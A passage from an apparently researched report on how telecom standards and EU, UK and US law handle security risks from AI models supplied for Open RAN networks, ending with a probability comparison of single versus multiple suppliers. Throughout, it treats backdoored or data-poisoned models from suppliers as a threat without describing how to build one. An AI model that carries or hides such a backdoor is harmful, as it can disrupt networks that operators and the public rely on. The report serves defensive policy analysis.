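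Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee that wrote the standard, says in TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* that organisations can have "full confidence" in the resulting systems. But according to the standard, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Slides by Cadzow, published by the Polish research institute NASK, also mention an ETSI report on AI security in telecoms, but the report's stated purpose is to investigate the issues.

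### O-RAN's requirements for models and applications

O-RAN's requirements apply more directly to the products operators buy, but they differ between editions. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1 of the alliance's document, whose last recorded changes date from March 2024. None of its headings mentions AI or machine learning. By version 14.0, dated February 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE listed AI security among its mandatory requirements. A contract that cites only the ETSI edition may therefore omit the AI security requirements.

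Several of the newer items protect the confidentiality of the training data or the model itself. Differential privacy adds noise so that outsiders can't recover individual records from a model, and hiding a model's energy use and response time makes it harder to copy. These measures do little against a supplier that has trained a model to behave harmfully. Secure data sourcing and poisoning prevention address that problem, but an operator can't verify either without seeing the supplier's data and training process.

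Besides the signature and the bill of materials, the alliance requires providers to document known vulnerabilities in their applications. An annex in the ETSI edition adds scans and penetration tests during development, more scans at onboarding and continuous monitoring afterwards. Under the annex, the application provider must share the results with the operator. Because the annex is informative, not binding, the operator should include this requirement in its contract.

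The alliance's security group has also proposed a trusted service provider, an outside body that would check an xApp's signature, format and operation before the operator's management system accepts it. According to *Zero-Trust Strategies*, the proposal isn't part of the official standards and doesn't define how the outside body should test behaviour. The paper also found that the group acknowledges the danger of malicious rApps but gives no procedure for vetting them.

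### NESAS and FS.31

The Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which the GSMA and 3GPP created, has two parts. Auditors examine how a vendor develops and maintains its products, and an accredited laboratory tests a particular product against 3GPP's security specifications. Those tests cover matters such as authentication, protection of stored data, malformed messages and known vulnerabilities. One specification, TS 33.521, covers the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), but a laboratory can complete its tests without judging whether the NWDAF's predictions are right.

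NESAS is voluntary and was designed for network equipment. Ericsson has its basebands, the signal-processing units of a base station, assessed under it. A NESAS report on a baseband doesn't cover another company's xApp that later controls the same cell.

Operators assess themselves against FS.31, the GSMA's checklist of baseline security controls. It covers areas such as the radio network, the core and daily operations. An operator can use it to check whether it has a process for vetting suppliers, but the checklist does not include any tests of models.

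NESAS and FS.31 assess the software and the processes around a model. O-RAN's list and EN 304 223 mention a model's behaviour in their provisions on robustness and repeated evaluation, but neither specifies what result counts as a pass.

### European Union law

The Cyber Resilience Act applies directly to suppliers of hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device, including companies that sell xApps and makers of base stations. Since 11 September 2026, these manufacturers have had to notify the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products. They must also inform affected users. The reporting duty seems to cover a backdoor that somebody has triggered.

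Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to check third-party components, keep a bill of materials, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. These duties would cover a base model inside an xApp, and would fall on the company that sells the xApp. The base model's author may be exempt, since the Act largely excludes open-source software that nobody sells. The Act also defines software as computer code, so a supplier that delivers only weights could argue that it sells no software. Services that run entirely in a supplier's cloud are mostly outside the Act too.

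NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important organisations, applies to operators through national laws. Operators must manage the risks from their direct suppliers, taking into account each supplier's vulnerabilities and development practices. Large equipment makers also have duties under NIS2, but those concern the security of their own organisations. A small software company that supplies an xApp will usually be affected by the directive only through its contract with the operator.

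The AI Act contains the most specific legal text on the attacks described here. It requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to mislead a model. High-risk systems include safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, such as public mobile networks.

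This probably doesn't cover many radio controllers. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe such safety components as systems that protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as a fire alarm control in a data centre. An xApp that divides capacity to improve performance probably isn't a safety component, although a supplier that advertises it for ambulance services would have a weaker case for excluding it.

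If the Act applies, the company that sells the xApp under its own name is the provider. It must have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs from them. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement. The operator is a deployer, with lighter duties, unless it changes the system substantially and becomes the provider. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own conformity, without an outside body.

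These duties aren't in force yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI took effect in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month. Separate rules already require makers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. This could help an operator whose rApps come from a language model, but the rules don't cover a small slicing controller because it isn't a general-purpose model.

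### UK and US rules

The UK regulates operators under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 and regulations that followed in 2022. An operator must identify and reduce the risks from its suppliers, and its contracts must require suppliers to disclose such risks, help resolve incidents and let the operator monitor their work on the network. The operator also needs a written plan for keeping the network running if a supply stops. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine an operator up to 10 per cent of its turnover. These rules cover contracts with model suppliers like any others, so several of the contract terms above are compulsory for the operator. The government can also name a vendor as a security risk, but the resulting directions bind operators rather than the vendor.

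US rules depend mainly on who the supplier is. The Federal Communications Commission keeps a list of equipment and services that it considers a threat to national security, including Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment. Operators can't spend federal subsidies on anything on the list, and the commission no longer authorises new equipment that is on it. The Commerce Department can also prohibit deals for technology, including software, from suppliers linked to countries such as China and Russia. None of these rules would stop a domestic company from selling an xApp that it had unknowingly trained on a poisoned public dataset.

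| Law | Model supplier | Equipment vendor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Directly, if it sells the model in a product | Directly | Only if it sells such products |
| NIS2 | Usually through the operator's contract | Directly for its own security, otherwise through the contract | Directly |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Directly as provider, or by agreement as a component supplier | The same | As deployer, or as provider after a substantial change |
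| UK telecom security rules | Through the contract | Through the contract | Directly |
| US supply-chain rules | If its product is listed or the government blocks the deal | The same, and listed equipment gets no new authorisation | Limits on what it may buy |

### More suppliers or fewer

Most of these rules assume that an operator can refuse a bad supplier. Supporters of open networks argue that it can do so only if another company's product would work in its place. Vodafone's *Open RAN Security White Paper* (2022) bases its security requirements on a risk analysis that assumes zero trust, meaning that no component is trusted merely because it is inside the network. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom buy base stations, so more competition between vendors saves them money.

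In a joint paper, Ericsson and AT&T argue that open, standardised interfaces can expose flaws sooner and so lead to faster patches. Ericsson sells open network equipment to AT&T, and one of the paper's Ericsson authors co-chairs the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group. The argument is plausible for interfaces, which many engineers can examine, but it has little bearing on a supplier's sealed model. The companies also concede that AI security is still at an early stage, while protections for open interfaces are mature.

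*Zero-Trust Strategies*, by university researchers, argues, by contrast, that splitting the network among suppliers enlarges and complicates the attack surface. The NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together EU governments and agencies, reached a similar view in 2022. It expected more entry points for attackers in the short term, and more choice of suppliers later if the technology matured. AT&T has committed its radio network to open interfaces, but its technology chief, Jeremy Legg, has warned that third-party software providers could pose risks beyond a single operator's network, TelecomTV reports.

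Governments have their own interest in Open RAN because those that exclude Chinese vendors need alternatives. A report on the website of Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet covers the advantages and security challenges of Open RAN and includes a checklist.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how an operator arranges its suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of delivering a backdoored model in a given year, independently of the others. With one supplier for the whole network, the operator has a 2 per cent chance of a backdoor in every cell. With five suppliers, the chance that at least one delivers a backdoor is

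1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent

If each of the five suppliers serves a fifth of the cells, a backdoor from one supplier affects only a fifth of the network. The average share of cells affected is still 2 per cent, but the chance of losing the whole network is about 3 in a billion. If every cell runs an xApp from all five suppliers, and any one xApp can disrupt the cell, the chance of a backdoor in every cell rises to 9.6 per cent.

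O-RAN controllers are built to run several applications side by side, which resembles the second arrangement unless permissions and isolation separate the applications. The five suppliers may also have used the same base model or dataset. Their faults then wouldn't be independent, and the figure of 3 in a billion would be far too low.

Replacing a supplier takes preparation even with open interfaces. The operator needs a second xApp that it has already tested on its own network, and a contract that lets it keep the first one running until the second takes over.
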